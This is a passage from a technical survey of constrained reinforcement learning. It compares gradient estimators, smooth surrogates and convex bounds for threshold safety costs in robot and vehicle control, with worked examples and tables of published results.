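The tests used a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged Hopper and a four-legged Ant. Onoda and colleagues made contact harsher by raising its stiffness to 10 times the usual value for the Ant and 50 times for the Hopper. IVW-H earned the most reward on both. GIPPO, an earlier method that adds simulator gradients to PPO, did about as well as plain IVW on the Ant but failed on the Hopper. On the cart, all the methods except the pure score-function one reached similar rewards.

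The clearest evidence comes from AoBG. If hidden jumps had been the main obstacle, AoBG should have beaten IVW at some value of γ by limiting the bias. Onoda and colleagues tried values from 10 to a million, and AoBG did not beat IVW at any of them. They therefore concluded that controlling variance often matters more than detecting jumps in practical robot control. However, these tasks had smooth rewards, and their contact forces were stiff rather than discontinuous.

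### Applying the weighting rules to an indicator

None of these experiments used a pure indicator cost, so the following is deduced from the formulas. In the one-step example, with θ = 0.7, σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the true cost gradient is −1.21, but every pathwise sample is 0, so v₁ is also 0. If the score-function samples vary at all, IVW sets α to 1, giving full weight to the uninformative pathwise estimate. Without a critic, IVW-H does the same at each time step.

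Adding a smooth reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reward is −m², so that the robot does better close to the obstacle, and the score-function estimate uses the noise-free run as its baseline. With exact variances, IVW gives:

| Multiplier λ | True gradient | Weight on pathwise estimate | Average gradient with IVW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.40 | 0.966 | −1.40 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.983 | −1.38 |
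| 10 | 10.7 | 0.9998 | −1.40 |
| 100 | 119.6 | 0.999998 | −1.40 |

A positive gradient moves the robot away from the obstacle. Raising λ makes the score-function estimate noisier, so IVW gives it less weight, and the reduction in weight more than cancels the increase in λ. The push towards safety never exceeds about 0.022, while the pull towards the obstacle is 1.40. A multiplier method would keep raising λ with no effect on the policy.

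AoBG limits how much of the gradient is lost. For the indicator alone, g₁ is 0 and B is the length of g₀, so the rule shortens g₀ by γ − ε, or reduces it to 0 if it is shorter than that. With γ − ε = 0.5, a score-function estimate of −1.21 becomes −0.71. The γ of 1,000 used for tennis could reduce it to 0.

DDCG does better on a pure indicator. If a batch contains both safe and unsafe samples, the costs vary while all the gradients are 0. With the expected 15.9% of samples unsafe, the right side of the test is about 4.7 and the left side is 0, apart from the allowance ε_v. The test therefore fails, and DDCG correctly switches to the score-function gradient. If every sample is safe, as in 18% of batches of 10, both sides are 0 and the test passes, so passing doesn't rule out a nearby threshold. That update loses no information, because the score-function estimate with a noise-free baseline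 is also 0.

A smooth reward can also keep DDCG from detecting the jump. With the reward −m², c = 0.3 and λ = 1, using exact values in the test gives 0.16 on the left and −0.46 on the right, so DDCG accepts the pathwise gradient and loses nearly all of the cost's contribution. It rejects that gradient only when λ exceeds about 1.1.

However, a designer who wrote the indicator doesn't need to detect it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a program can differentiate the smooth reward through the simulator and use the score-function gradient only for the cost. The cost gradient would be as noisy as in the last section, but it would no longer vanish.

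### Sampling on the boundary

Lee and colleagues estimate the missing boundary term directly, using samples placed exactly on the threshold. Their method draws all but one of the noise variables, then solves for the value of the last one that puts the outcome on the threshold.

For an indicator cost, suppose the margin is m = μ(θ) + a₁ε₁ + … + a_nε_n, where the ε's are independent standard normal draws and the a's are fixed. Choosing a variable ε_j with a_j ≠ 0, the estimate is

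$$\nabla_\theta P(m<\delta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\varphi(\varepsilon_j^*)}{|a_j|}\,\nabla_\theta\mu\right],\qquad \varepsilon_j^*=\frac{\delta-\mu-\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\varepsilon_i}{a_j}.$$

Suppose there are two noise variables, each with a weight of 0.2, and that μ = θ = 0.7 and δ = 0.5. If the first draw is 0.5, the second must be −1.5 to reach the threshold, and the sample contributes −0.65 to the gradient estimate. If the first draw is −1, the second must be 0, and the sample contributes −1.99. The average over many draws approaches the true gradient, −1.10. Every sample contributes to this estimate, whereas only unsafe samples contribute to the score-function estimate without a baseline. With a single noise variable, as in the earlier example, the formula gives −1.21 without any sampling.

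Lee and colleagues tested the method on three statistical models, where the components of its gradient had far lower variance than those of the score-function estimator. The variance was about 36 times lower for a model of text-message counts and about 200 times lower for one of influenza deaths. The extra boundary samples added at most 72% to the computing time of the ordinary pathwise method. On a model of a thermostat with 80 conditional statements, the ordinary method converged to a worse solution, possibly because of its bias.

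In these models, the location of every boundary was available to the program, and each boundary was flat when expressed in terms of the noise variables. Robot simulations rarely meet both requirements. The edge of the robot's zone is a circle, and the margin at step 500 depends on hundreds of earlier actions through nonlinear dynamics. Finding the value of one noise variable that puts the robot exactly on the edge would mean solving an equation through the simulator, and that equation might have several solutions or none. Each of the 1,000 steps also adds its own boundary. Lee and colleagues reduce the work by sampling one boundary at random per update, but this doesn't make the boundaries flat.

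### CGPO: predicting the cost of the next policy

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, use pathwise gradients for the constraint itself. Methods such as CPO predict how an update will change the cost from discounted advantages over an endless episode, although the budget usually applies to a plain sum over a fixed number of steps. In a simple test by Dai and colleagues, the error of this prediction was larger than the actual change in cost. Their algorithm, Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), instead extends the cost along a straight line from the current parameters:

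$$\hat J_C(\theta+u)=J_C(\theta)+u^{\top}\nabla_\theta J_C(\theta).$$

The prediction error is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of the update u, so CGPO limits that length. If no update within the limit can meet the budget, CGPO takes the step that reduces cost fastest. If every update within the limit meets the budget, it takes the step that raises reward fastest. Otherwise, it solves for the best update that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. CGPO also adjusts the limit during training, shrinking it when predictions are poor or when the error is too large relative to the gap between the cost and the budget.

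Dai and colleagues tested CGPO with position limits on a robot arm and a cart with a pole, and speed limits on HalfCheetah and the Ant, using five seeds per task. On the cart, CGPO found a good policy within the limit after 1.8 million steps, while four sampling methods took between 5.0 and 6.8 million. Near the limit, 4% of CGPO's updates on the cart and 6% on the Ant violated the constraint, compared with 46% and 58% for a multiplier method. Both methods used the same kind of simulator gradient, so CGPO's lower violation rates probably come from how it chooses its updates.

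These results apply to threshold costs only if the costs in the tests had no slope, but the costs seem to have had one. Plain backpropagation with a multiplier has no critic to supply a slope, yet it also found good policies within the limits on the cart, the arm and HalfCheetah. With an indicator cost, it would have trained on the reward alone and met the limits only by luck. Dai and colleagues say that they kept the physics differentiable when they added the limits, and their theory assumes that J_C is differentiable in θ. Neither statement settles whether the costs had a slope, because the expected value of an indicator can be smooth in θ while its pathwise gradient is zero.

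With a true indicator, CGPO's linear approximation would predict that no update changes the cost. An over-budget policy would then have no direction in which to reduce it, and the step formula would divide zero by zero. But CGPO differentiates through only short stretches of an episode and uses a cost critic for the remainder, so any slope would come from the critic. The formula scales that slope to a full-length step, even if the slope is tiny or inaccurate. For two tasks without usable simulator gradients, Dai and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the environment and differentiated through that instead. CGPO improved while respecting the limits, though it needed extra computation. With an indicator cost, the gradient would again depend on how well a network had learned the threshold.

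## Replacing the step with a smooth one

A designer can replace the step with a surrogate cost that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the margin falls past δ. The policy then trains on this surrogate, which has a slope at the threshold without relying on a trained network to supply one, and a differentiable simulator can backpropagate through it.

### Sigmoid and normal-curve steps

The two usual surrogates are

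$$s\!\left(\frac{\delta-m}{T}\right)\ \text{with}\ s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-m}{T}\right).$$

The sigmoid and the normal cumulative distribution function are two smooth replacements for the indicator. Both equal ½ when the margin m is at the threshold δ. The temperature T has the same units as the margin and sets the width of the rise. As T shrinks, both functions approach the indicator everywhere except at m = δ.

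The slope at the threshold is −0.25/T for the sigmoid and −0.40/T for the normal curve, and both slopes shrink quickly with distance. At a distance of 3T from the threshold, the sigmoid's slope is 18% of its peak and the normal curve's is 1%. At 5T, the sigmoid's is 2.7% and the normal curve's is a few millionths. With T = 2 centimetres, both curves give practically no gradient for a robot half a metre inside the zone.

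The sigmoid's longer tail provides a gradient further from the zone, but it also assigns cost to safe robots. With T = 0.1, a robot that stays half a metre outside the zone for 1,000 steps accumulates a smooth cost of 6.7, more than a quarter of Safety Gym's budget, without taking an unsafe step. With the normal curve, the total would be 0.0003. *A hitchhiker's guide to Poisson gradient estimation* (2026) found a related problem when using sigmoids to make random counts differentiable. The results were very sensitive to temperature, which the paper attributes to the sigmoid's infinite tails. A cubic step that is exactly flat outside a fixed interval was more accurate and more robust. However, a policy trained with such a step would get no gradient outside that interval.

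### The temperature trade-off

With Gaussian noise, the normal-curve step gives simple formulas. In the one-step example, the margin is θ + σε, with θ = 0.7, σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5. The expected smooth cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-m}{T}\right)\right]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+T^2}}\right).$$

This is the probability of a violation if the margin had extra noise of size T. The smooth step therefore blurs the threshold as policy noise does, but without making the robot move more erratically. It gives a gradient even when nothing is random, and it can also help a policy that is deep in the zone. At θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.05, where the true gradient was only −0.003, a step with T = 0.1 gives a gradient of −0.72.

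The table compares pathwise gradients through the smooth step with the score-function estimate from the indicator:

| Method | Expected cost | Average gradient | Standard deviation per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth step, T = 0.1 | 0.186 | −1.196 | 1.40 |
| Smooth step, T = 0.02 | 0.160 | −1.210 | 3.95 |
| Smooth step, T = 0.001 | 0.159 | −1.210 | 18 |
| Score function, indicator | 0.159 | −1.210 | 2.92 |

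The noise grows as the step narrows, as it did for the steep ramp. A single gradient sample is g = −φ((δ − m)/T)/T. With p for the density of the margin, substituting u = (δ − m)/T gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2]=\frac1T\int\varphi(u)^2\,p(\delta-Tu)\,du\;\approx\;\frac{0.282\,p(\delta)}{T}.$$

The average of g stays close to −p(δ), so the variance grows as 1/T. Making the step ten times steeper multiplies the standard deviation by about 3.2. For very small T, most batches contain no sample on the slope, which is the empirical bias described in the previous section. The sigmoid's constant is 1/6 instead of 0.282, but the sigmoid also rises over a wider range at the same T.

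The smooth step is less noisy than the score-function estimate as long as T is above about 3.4 centimetres. This example understates the smooth step's advantage because it has only one action. Suppose that 100 actions each add noise of 0.02 to the margin, so the total is still 0.2, and that θ shifts only one of them. The score-function estimate then has a standard deviation of 20, because the other 99 actions also affect whether the step is unsafe. The smooth step's standard deviation stays at 1.40 for T = 0.1, and it would be as noisy only if T fell below a millimetre.

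The one-step example also overstates the smooth step's accuracy. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025), on estimating how failure probabilities respond to a design change, finds that the bias of this kind of smoothing is proportional to the square of the width, and recommends choosing the width to balance bias against variance. The size of the bias depends on how sharply the density curves at the threshold, and a normal density has no curvature exactly one standard deviation from its centre, which is where the threshold lies in the example. At θ = 0.9, a temperature of 0.1 gives −0.36 instead of −0.27, an error of a third. With 1,000 samples, the best temperature there is about 0.045 and the typical error is 17%, not much better than the score function's 21%.

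Score-function estimates have a similar trade-off in the policy noise σ. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) derives an upper bound on their variance that grows as 1/σ² as σ shrinks. Unlike T, which an engineer can change without affecting any episode, σ also determines how the robot behaves.

### A sigmoid for the gradient, a count for the weight

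The surrogate has to be smooth only where the program differentiates it. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) uses this in an algorithm called CCAC. In the paper's test, a car had to follow another closely while keeping a gap of more than 2 metres for all 80 steps, with a probability of at least 90% or 99.9%.

At each update, CCAC simulates 8,192 trajectories with a known model of the cars and computes the share p̂ in which the gap never gets too small. If p̂ meets the target 1 − α, the policy trains on the reward alone. Otherwise, CCAC adds a safety term to the gradient, with a weight proportional to the shortfall 1 − α − p̂. It finds the term's direction by backpropagating through the summed step costs, with a sigmoid of temperature 0.1 metres in place of each indicator.

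With the 90% target, CCAC reached 90.28% and a return of 50.2. A model-free method that limited the expected number of unsafe steps reached 99.72% but had a return of only 31.8, which shows how conservative such a limit can be in practice. Fixed penalties were hard to tune, because a weight of 10 gave a policy that was safe in 0.18% of runs and a weight of 20 gave one that was safe in all of them. With the 99.9% target, CCAC fell just short, at 99.88%.

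CCAC still follows the gradient of the expected count, although its target is the joint safe probability. Its successor, the separated proportional-integral Lagrangian (SPIL), approximates the gradient of that probability directly. In *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021) said they believed this was the first use of such a gradient in reinforcement learning with a probabilistic constraint. That version also rescaled the safety gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Rescaling helps when the two gradients differ greatly in size, but if hardly any trajectory comes near the threshold, it magnifies a safety gradient that is mostly noise.

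### SPIL's smooth probability

Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, give the fuller account of the method. SPIL replaces the indicator of a safe step with

$$H_T(m-\delta)=\frac{1+b_1T}{1+b_2T\,e^{-(m-\delta)/T}},\qquad 0<b_2<\frac{b_1}{1+b_1},\quad 0<T<1,$$

and multiplies over the N steps of the horizon:

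$$P_T(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{t=1}^{N}H_T(m_t-\delta)\Bigr].$$

If H were the exact indicator, P_T would be the joint safe probability. Its gradient has the same structure as the boundary-term formula for that probability:

$$\nabla_\theta P_T=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{N}H_T'(m_t-\delta)\,\nabla_\theta m_t\prod_{k\ne t}H_T(m_k-\delta)\Bigr].$$

A trajectory that passes deep through the zone contributes almost nothing here, as with the exact gradients, but it does contribute to the gradient of CCAC's sum.

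SPIL relies on a theorem from *Analytic approximation and differentiability of joint chance constraints* (Geletu, Hoffmann and Li, 2019). It shows that as T approaches zero, the gradient of P_T converges to the gradient of the joint safe probability, uniformly over a small region around the current parameters. Peng and colleagues therefore fix T at a small value. However, the theorem applies to exact expectations. It does not cover the noise in a finite batch, and that noise grows as T shrinks.

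It also doesn't say how small T has to be. Rearranging the formula shows that H is a sigmoid of height 1 + b₁T, with its midpoint shifted into the unsafe region by

$$T\ln\frac{1}{b_2T}.$$

This shift makes the approximation much less accurate than an ordinary smooth step at the same temperature. With SPIL's settings of b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.45, the one-step example gives:

| Temperature | SPIL's value for the safe probability | Gradient |
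|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Exact | 0.84 | 1.21 |

At a temperature of T = 0.1, the "probability" exceeds 1 and the gradient is 79% too small. At T = 0.001, the gradient is only 4% too small, but it is noisy because only about 29 of 4,096 samples fall within 3T of the midpoint. The typical sampling error is just under a fifth of the gradient.

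Peng and colleagues avoid the first problem by using P_T only for the direction of the policy update. As in CCAC, the program counts the safe trajectories among the M it simulates and uses that share, p̂, to set the multiplier. If P_T set the multiplier instead, a policy that was safe 84% of the time would look 94% safe at T = 0.02, and the multiplier would fall even though the policy missed a 90% target.

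The multiplier combines the current shortfall with the accumulated one:

$$\Delta=1-\alpha-\hat p,\qquad I\leftarrow\max(0,\,I+K_S\Delta),\qquad \lambda=\max(0,\,K_P\Delta+K_I I).$$

The policy then moves along (∇J_R + λ∇P_T)/(1 + λ), where dividing by 1 + λ keeps the step size steady. The "separated" in SPIL's name refers to K_S, which is 1 when the shortfall is at most 5 percentage points, 0.3 up to 20 points, and 0 above that. Without K_S, an unsafe starting policy can build up a large I that takes very long to shrink. With a target of 99.9%, even a perfectly safe policy exceeds the target by only 0.001, which lowers I by 0.001 per update, so reducing it by 5 would take 5,000 updates.

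### Tests on simulated cars and a real robot

The SPIL car-following task lasts 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the front car's speed varies at random. The reward is higher for driving fast and close behind the front car, but the gap must stay above 2 metres. Each update used 4,096 trajectories and T = 0.001, and each result covers five runs.

SPIL met both the 90% and 99.9% targets without regular oscillations, and it earned the most reward of the methods that met them. A multiplier based only on the accumulated shortfall roughly met the targets but oscillated at 90%. Two versions based only on the current shortfall missed both targets. All the methods used the smooth gradient, so the comparison is evidence for SPIL's multiplier rule but not for its smooth step.

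To test the gradient, Peng and colleagues compared the smooth version with one that kept the multiplier rule but estimated the gradient of the safe probability with PPO. At the 99.9% target, the smooth version reached the required safety in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than the PPO version. They attribute the difference to PPO having to learn an accurate cost critic first. Both versions used a batch of 4,096 state-action pairs per iteration. But 4,096 trajectories of 40 steps contain about 164,000 simulated steps, so the smooth version may reduce simulation by less than it reduces iterations.

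They also varied three settings of the multiplier rule, one at a time, with the 90% target. The average safe probability stayed between 88.2% and 91.6%, and was slightly below 90% in six of the 13 configurations. They didn't vary the temperature, although varying it would have been more informative about the smooth step.

Peng and colleagues trained a policy in a simple model and ran it on a real two-wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a straight path at 0.3 metres per second and keep its centre more than 0.9 metres from the centre of a moving obstacle. The target was a 99% probability of doing so over 25 steps of 0.4 seconds. The robot received data on the obstacle's current motion but not its planned motion. In five scenarios, the robot passed the obstacle on either side or waited for it to pass, and it avoided collisions even when the experimenters steered the obstacle to block or hit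 it. Five runs can't confirm a 99% probability, and the paper reports that the robot kept the required distance most but not all of the time.

This policy was trained with T = 0.07, which makes the surrogate a poor measure of safety. Its midpoint lies 24 centimetres inside the limit. Peng and colleagues treat both machines as circles with a radius of 0.4 metres, so they touch when their centres are 0.8 metres apart. H gives that position a value of 0.95 even though the machines are in contact. The score for an episode should be a probability, but it can reach 1.07²⁵, or 5.4, if the episode stays far from the obstacle. The gradient still points away from the obstacle, and the counted violations can raise λ until the gradient's effect is strong enough.

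SPIL needs a differentiable model. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does not need one because it leaves the indicator unsmoothed and uses score-function gradients. It also checks safety separately from training and accepts a policy only when upper confidence bounds on its violation probabilities are within the limits.

### Surrogates that bound the indicator from above

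Constraining the surrogate is enough to guarantee safety if the surrogate is never below the indicator. Its average is then at least the probability of a violation, so limiting the average to α also limits the probability to α.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, build such surrogates from any nonnegative, nondecreasing, convex function ψ with ψ(0) = 1 and larger values for positive inputs. For every scale t > 0,

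$$P(m<\delta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\psi\!\left(\frac{\delta-m}{t}\right)\right].$$

Two standard choices are the hinge, ψ(z) = max(0, 1 + z), and the exponential, ψ(z) = e^z. The hinge is the tightest. Any convex ψ lies above 0 and above its tangent line at 0, which is 1 + az for some slope a, so it lies above max(0, 1 + az), which is the hinge with a different scale t. With the best t, the hinge condition requires the average margin in the worst fraction α of outcomes to be at least δ. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk. The exponential gives the Chernoff bound, as Stanford's lecture notes *Chance Constrained Optimization* set out. This bound is looser but easy to calculate for a sum of many independent random quantities.

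*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a bound that requires only the mean and variance of the cost, whatever its distribution. It estimates the gradients of both from sampled episodes, so it doesn't need a differentiable cost. Applied to the margin in the one-step example, the same inequality shows what such generality costs. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of a violation, each condition requires the following aim:

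| Condition | Smallest θ allowed | Actual chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.83 | 5% |
| Hinge | 0.91 | 2.0% |
| Exponential | 0.99 | 0.7% |
| Mean and variance only | 1.37 | 0.0007% |

Nemirovski and Shapiro saw the same conservatism when they built a portfolio from cash and 64 risky investments. They allowed the return to fall below a chosen level with a probability of at most 5%, but the portfolio found with the exponential bound fell below it in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations. They then loosened the limit in the surrogate problem to 30% and counted the actual failures. The failure rate was 4.3%, still within the 5% requirement, and the guaranteed profit rose from 5.9% to 6.9%. Like SPIL, this procedure optimizes a smooth function but judges the result by counting failures.

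To cover a whole episode, the designer can apply one of these bounds to the episode's smallest margin or divide α among the steps. Nemirovski and Shapiro also require the constraint to be convex in the decision variables, so that a solver can find the best solution efficiently. A neural network policy loses that advantage but keeps the safety guarantee, which depends only on ψ lying above the indicator. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2011) surveys this literature.

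A plain sigmoid gives no such guarantee because it is only slightly above ½ just inside the unsafe region, where the indicator is 1. Suppose a policy stays a metre outside the zone in 90% of episodes and goes one centimetre inside it in the other 10%. With T = 0.1, its average sigmoid cost is 0.053, so it would meet a limit of 0.06 despite violating the threshold in 10% of episodes. In the one-step example, the expected smooth cost of 0.186 was above the true cost of 0.159, but only because that policy aims outside the zone. At θ = 0.3, the smooth cost is 0.814, which is below the true cost of 0.841. Doubling the sigmoid would make it an upper bound, although not a convex one.

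SPIL's function also overestimates safety. Geletu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Optimization of Elliptic PDE Systems with a Smoothing Convex Approximation*, prove that H is above the indicator of a safe step at every margin. Because the factors in SPIL's product are all positive, the product is likewise above the indicator of a safe episode. P_T therefore always overstates the joint safe probability, and a policy could satisfy P_T ≥ 1 − α and still be too dangerous.

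The same function can provide a safe bound if it replaces the indicator of a violation instead:

$$1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[H_T(\delta-m)\bigr]\;\le\;P(m\ge\delta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[H_T(m-\delta)\bigr].$$

In the one-step example, where the true value is 0.84, the lower and upper bounds are 0.69 and 0.94 at T = 0.02, and 0.83 and 0.85 at T = 0.001. Unlike the hinge and the exponential, this lower bound becomes exact as T approaches zero. It also holds for whole episodes when applied to the smallest margin. SPIL could have used it to get a guarantee from the surrogate, but the bound's gradient would likewise have become noisier as T decreased.

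Another remedy is to tighten the threshold. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) penalized the squared amount by which a simulated bioreactor exceeded its limits. This penalty is close to zero for small violations, so it isn't an upper bound on the step either. They therefore moved the limits inwards and adjusted the distance by bisection until the number of safe runs met the target with a chosen confidence.

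Surrogates for discrete actions need the same check. *SafeAdapt* (2026) starts from a rule that a policy's most likely action must be safe, which is again an indicator. It trains on the total probability of all safe actions, which is differentiable. But if three safe actions have probabilities of 23.3% each and one unsafe action has 30%, the total is 70% and the most likely action is unsafe. With three safe actions, the total must exceed 75% to guarantee that the most likely action is safe.

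### Letting predicted uncertainty set the temperature

These methods require someone to choose T, but a model that predicts its own uncertainty can supply the width instead. *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) does this for physical systems on which every trial is expensive. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that fits a smooth function to data and gives each prediction a variance, which is larger where data are scarce. The paper uses one to learn how the state changes from one step to the next. To predict a whole episode, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model, approximating the state's distribution by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

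If the margin at step t has predicted mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t, the probability that the step is safe, and the approximate probability for the episode, are

$$q_t=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_t-\delta}{\sigma_t}\right),\qquad Q=\prod_{t=1}^{N}q_t.$$

Here q_t is one minus a normal-curve step applied to the mean margin μ_t, with σ_t as the temperature. Both μ_t and σ_t depend smoothly on the policy, so the chain rule gives the exact gradient of Q without sampling. In the one-step example, this gradient is 1.21. If the model predicts with little uncertainty that a policy goes deep into the unsafe region, σ_t is small and the gradient is still close to zero.

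The product treats the risks at different steps as independent. If ten successive steps each have a 5% risk, but the same episodes are unsafe at all ten, the true probability of staying safe is 95%, while the product gives 60%. This underestimate makes the method cautious, but errors from the normal approximation and the learned model can go in either direction.

The algorithm, SafePen, maximizes the expected reward plus ξQ, where ξ is an adjustable weight. It runs a new policy on the real system only if Q is above a set level, such as 0.9. If Q is too low, it raises ξ and trains again; if Q is very high, it lowers ξ for the next round. It relies on its model to decide which policies are safe to try, and corrects that model with data from trials on the real system.

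Polymenakos and colleagues tested SafePen on a simulated junction, where a car had to cross without hitting another. Over 48 runs, it had 30 collisions in 526 trials. A version with a fixed smooth penalty around the collision region had 614 collisions with a penalty weight of 1, 32 with a weight of 10, and 81 with a weight of 20, each in 720 trials.

Because the safety check uses Q, the training objective can use something else. Polymenakos and colleagues compared four safety terms over 32 runs:

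| Safety term in training | Collisions | Trials | Runs without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the q_t | 12 | 327 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the product | 4 | 166 | 4 |
| Sum of the q_t | 11 | 315 | 6 |
| Exponential penalties | 8 | 412 | 0 |

The sum equals the number of steps minus the expected number of unsafe ones, so the policy that maximizes it can differ from the one that maximizes the product. The logarithm of the product is maximized by the same policy as the product. It should also give a stronger gradient for very unsafe policies, because the product multiplies each step's gradient by the probabilities that all the other steps are safe. With 40 steps, each 50% likely to be safe, that factor is about two in a trillion. But in this test, training with the logarithm failed to find an acceptable policy in four runs, while training with the product never failed. With all four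 terms, collisions occurred in well under the permitted 10% of trials.

Polymenakos and colleagues used the sum in two further tests. In the first, SafePen heated two rooms through a shared air supply and never exceeded the temperature limit. It controlled the temperature about as accurately as a method without the constraint, which exceeded the limit for an average of 26 time steps over five episodes. In the second, SafePen controlled a swimming robot with limits on its joint angles. An average of one training episode in ten violated those limits, exactly the permitted rate.

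*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with neural networks. One network predicts the next state, and another learns the width of conformal prediction intervals, which are calibrated on data to contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. Because both networks are differentiable, gradients can train the policy to keep these intervals within the safe region, while PPO trains it to increase reward.

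## Costs that grow as clearance shrinks

A smooth step function approximates a count of unsafe steps, but its gradient fades on both sides of the threshold. A clearance cost instead rises as the margin shrinks. It penalizes deeper violations more, and often penalizes near misses too, so it can have a useful slope far from the threshold. However, because it doesn't count unsafe steps, the policy with the lowest clearance cost may not be the one with the fewest unsafe steps.

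### Hinge, softplus and exponential

Three shapes are common:

| Cost | Formula | Slope with respect to m |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, δ − m) | −1 below δ, 0 above |
| Softplus | T ln(1 + e^((δ−m)/T)) | −s((δ − m)/T), where s is the sigmoid |
| Exponential | e^(β(δ−m)) | −β e^(β(δ−m)) |

The hinge cost is the shortfall from the earlier discussion of kinks. It grows with depth inside the zone but is zero for near misses, unless the designer adds a buffer b and uses max(0, δ + b − m). The softplus cost is a smooth version of the hinge. Its slope is the negative of the sigmoid step, so it stays close to −1 deep inside the zone, where a smooth step is almost flat. The exponential cost is positive at every margin, and β sets how fast it falls with distance.

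In the one-step example with σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, an exponential cost with β = 4 has an expected gradient of −0.50 at θ = 1.1, where the true gradient of the violation probability is −0.022. The exponential cost gives a clear signal even in a batch without violations, but that signal is the gradient of a different objective. It pushes the policy toward more clearance even though the policy is already safe 99.9% of the time.

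Added up over an episode, these charges can reverse the ranking of routes. Suppose the robot can pass the zone in three ways, and is far from it at all other steps. The table uses T = 0.1 and β = 4:

| Route | Unsafe steps | Hinge | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, 30 cm inside | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16.6 |
| 10 steps, 1 cm inside | 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10.4 |
| 40 steps, 10 cm outside | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 26.8 |

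The indicator and hinge costs are both lowest on the safe route, but they rank the two violations in opposite order. The softplus cost is lowest on the route that cuts the edge of the zone. The exponential cost is highest on the safe route, because its 40 near misses add up to more than 5 deep violations. If we take each route's largest exponential cost instead of the sum, the values are 3.3, 1.04 and 0.67, and the safe route is best again.

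### A bounded cost for quadrotors

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) combine a clearance cost with a smooth version of this maximum. They train a drone to fly to a target among vertical cylinders by backpropagating through a differentiable simulator. The margin m is the distance from the drone's centre of mass to the surface of the nearest obstacle, negative inside the obstacle, and δ is 0.

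Their starting point was a fixed penalty that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, had used to train drones that flew through real forests at up to 20 metres per second. That penalty adds a squared hinge with a one-metre buffer to a steep softplus, and multiplies the sum by the speed at which the drone approaches the obstacle:

$$v\,\bigl[\max(0,\,1-m)^2+2.5\ln(1+e^{-32m})\bigr].$$

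The factor v removes the penalty when the drone hovers or moves away. Zhang and colleagues write the softplus with the opposite sign, which would make it rise with distance. The version above matches Tan and colleagues' description, in which the cost grows linearly inside an obstacle.

Their own cost is

$$c(m)=\bigl[1+(c_{\max}-1)\tanh\bigl(K\,S(-m)\bigr)\bigr]\,e^{-\beta S(m)},\qquad S(x)=\tfrac{1}{60}\ln(1+e^{60x}),$$

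with β = 4, K = 1 and c_max = 2. The function S is a sharp softplus, close to x when x is positive and to 0 when it is negative. Outside an obstacle the cost is therefore about e^(−4m). Inside, it rises from 1 towards 2 and levels off. The table compares it with the fixed penalty at an approach speed of 1 metre per second:

| Clearance m | Bounded cost | Its slope | Fixed penalty | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
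| 0.5 m | 0.14 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 m | 0.67 | −2.7 | 0.91 | −4.9 |
| 0 | 0.97 | −2.4 | 2.7 | −42 |
| −0.1 m | 1.10 | −1.0 | 9.3 | −79 |
| −0.5 m | 1.46 | −0.8 | 42 | −83 |

With the fixed penalty, one bad collision can outweigh the rest of a batch. The bounded cost prevents that, but its gradient is smaller for a drone inside an obstacle than for one just outside.

### Log-mean-exp and the multiplier

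To combine the step costs, Tan and colleagues use the log-mean-exp (LME):

$$\mathrm{LME}_\kappa=\frac1\kappa\ln\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}e^{\kappa c_t}\Bigr).$$

They call κ a temperature, but it works in the opposite direction to T, since a larger κ makes the function sharper. When κ is near 0 the LME is close to the mean, and as κ grows it approaches the maximum. The sum lies between e^(κ max c) and N times that value, so

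$$\max_t c_t-\frac{\ln N}{\kappa}\;\le\;\mathrm{LME}_\kappa\;\le\;\max_t c_t.$$

Suppose one step out of 300 has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. With κ = 20, the LME is (20 − ln 300)/20 = 0.715, while the mean is 0.003. If ten steps have a cost of 1, the LME rises only to 0.83. If the episode has 600 steps and one of them has a cost of 1, the LME is 0.68, so episode length matters little.

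The gradient is a weighted average of the step gradients:

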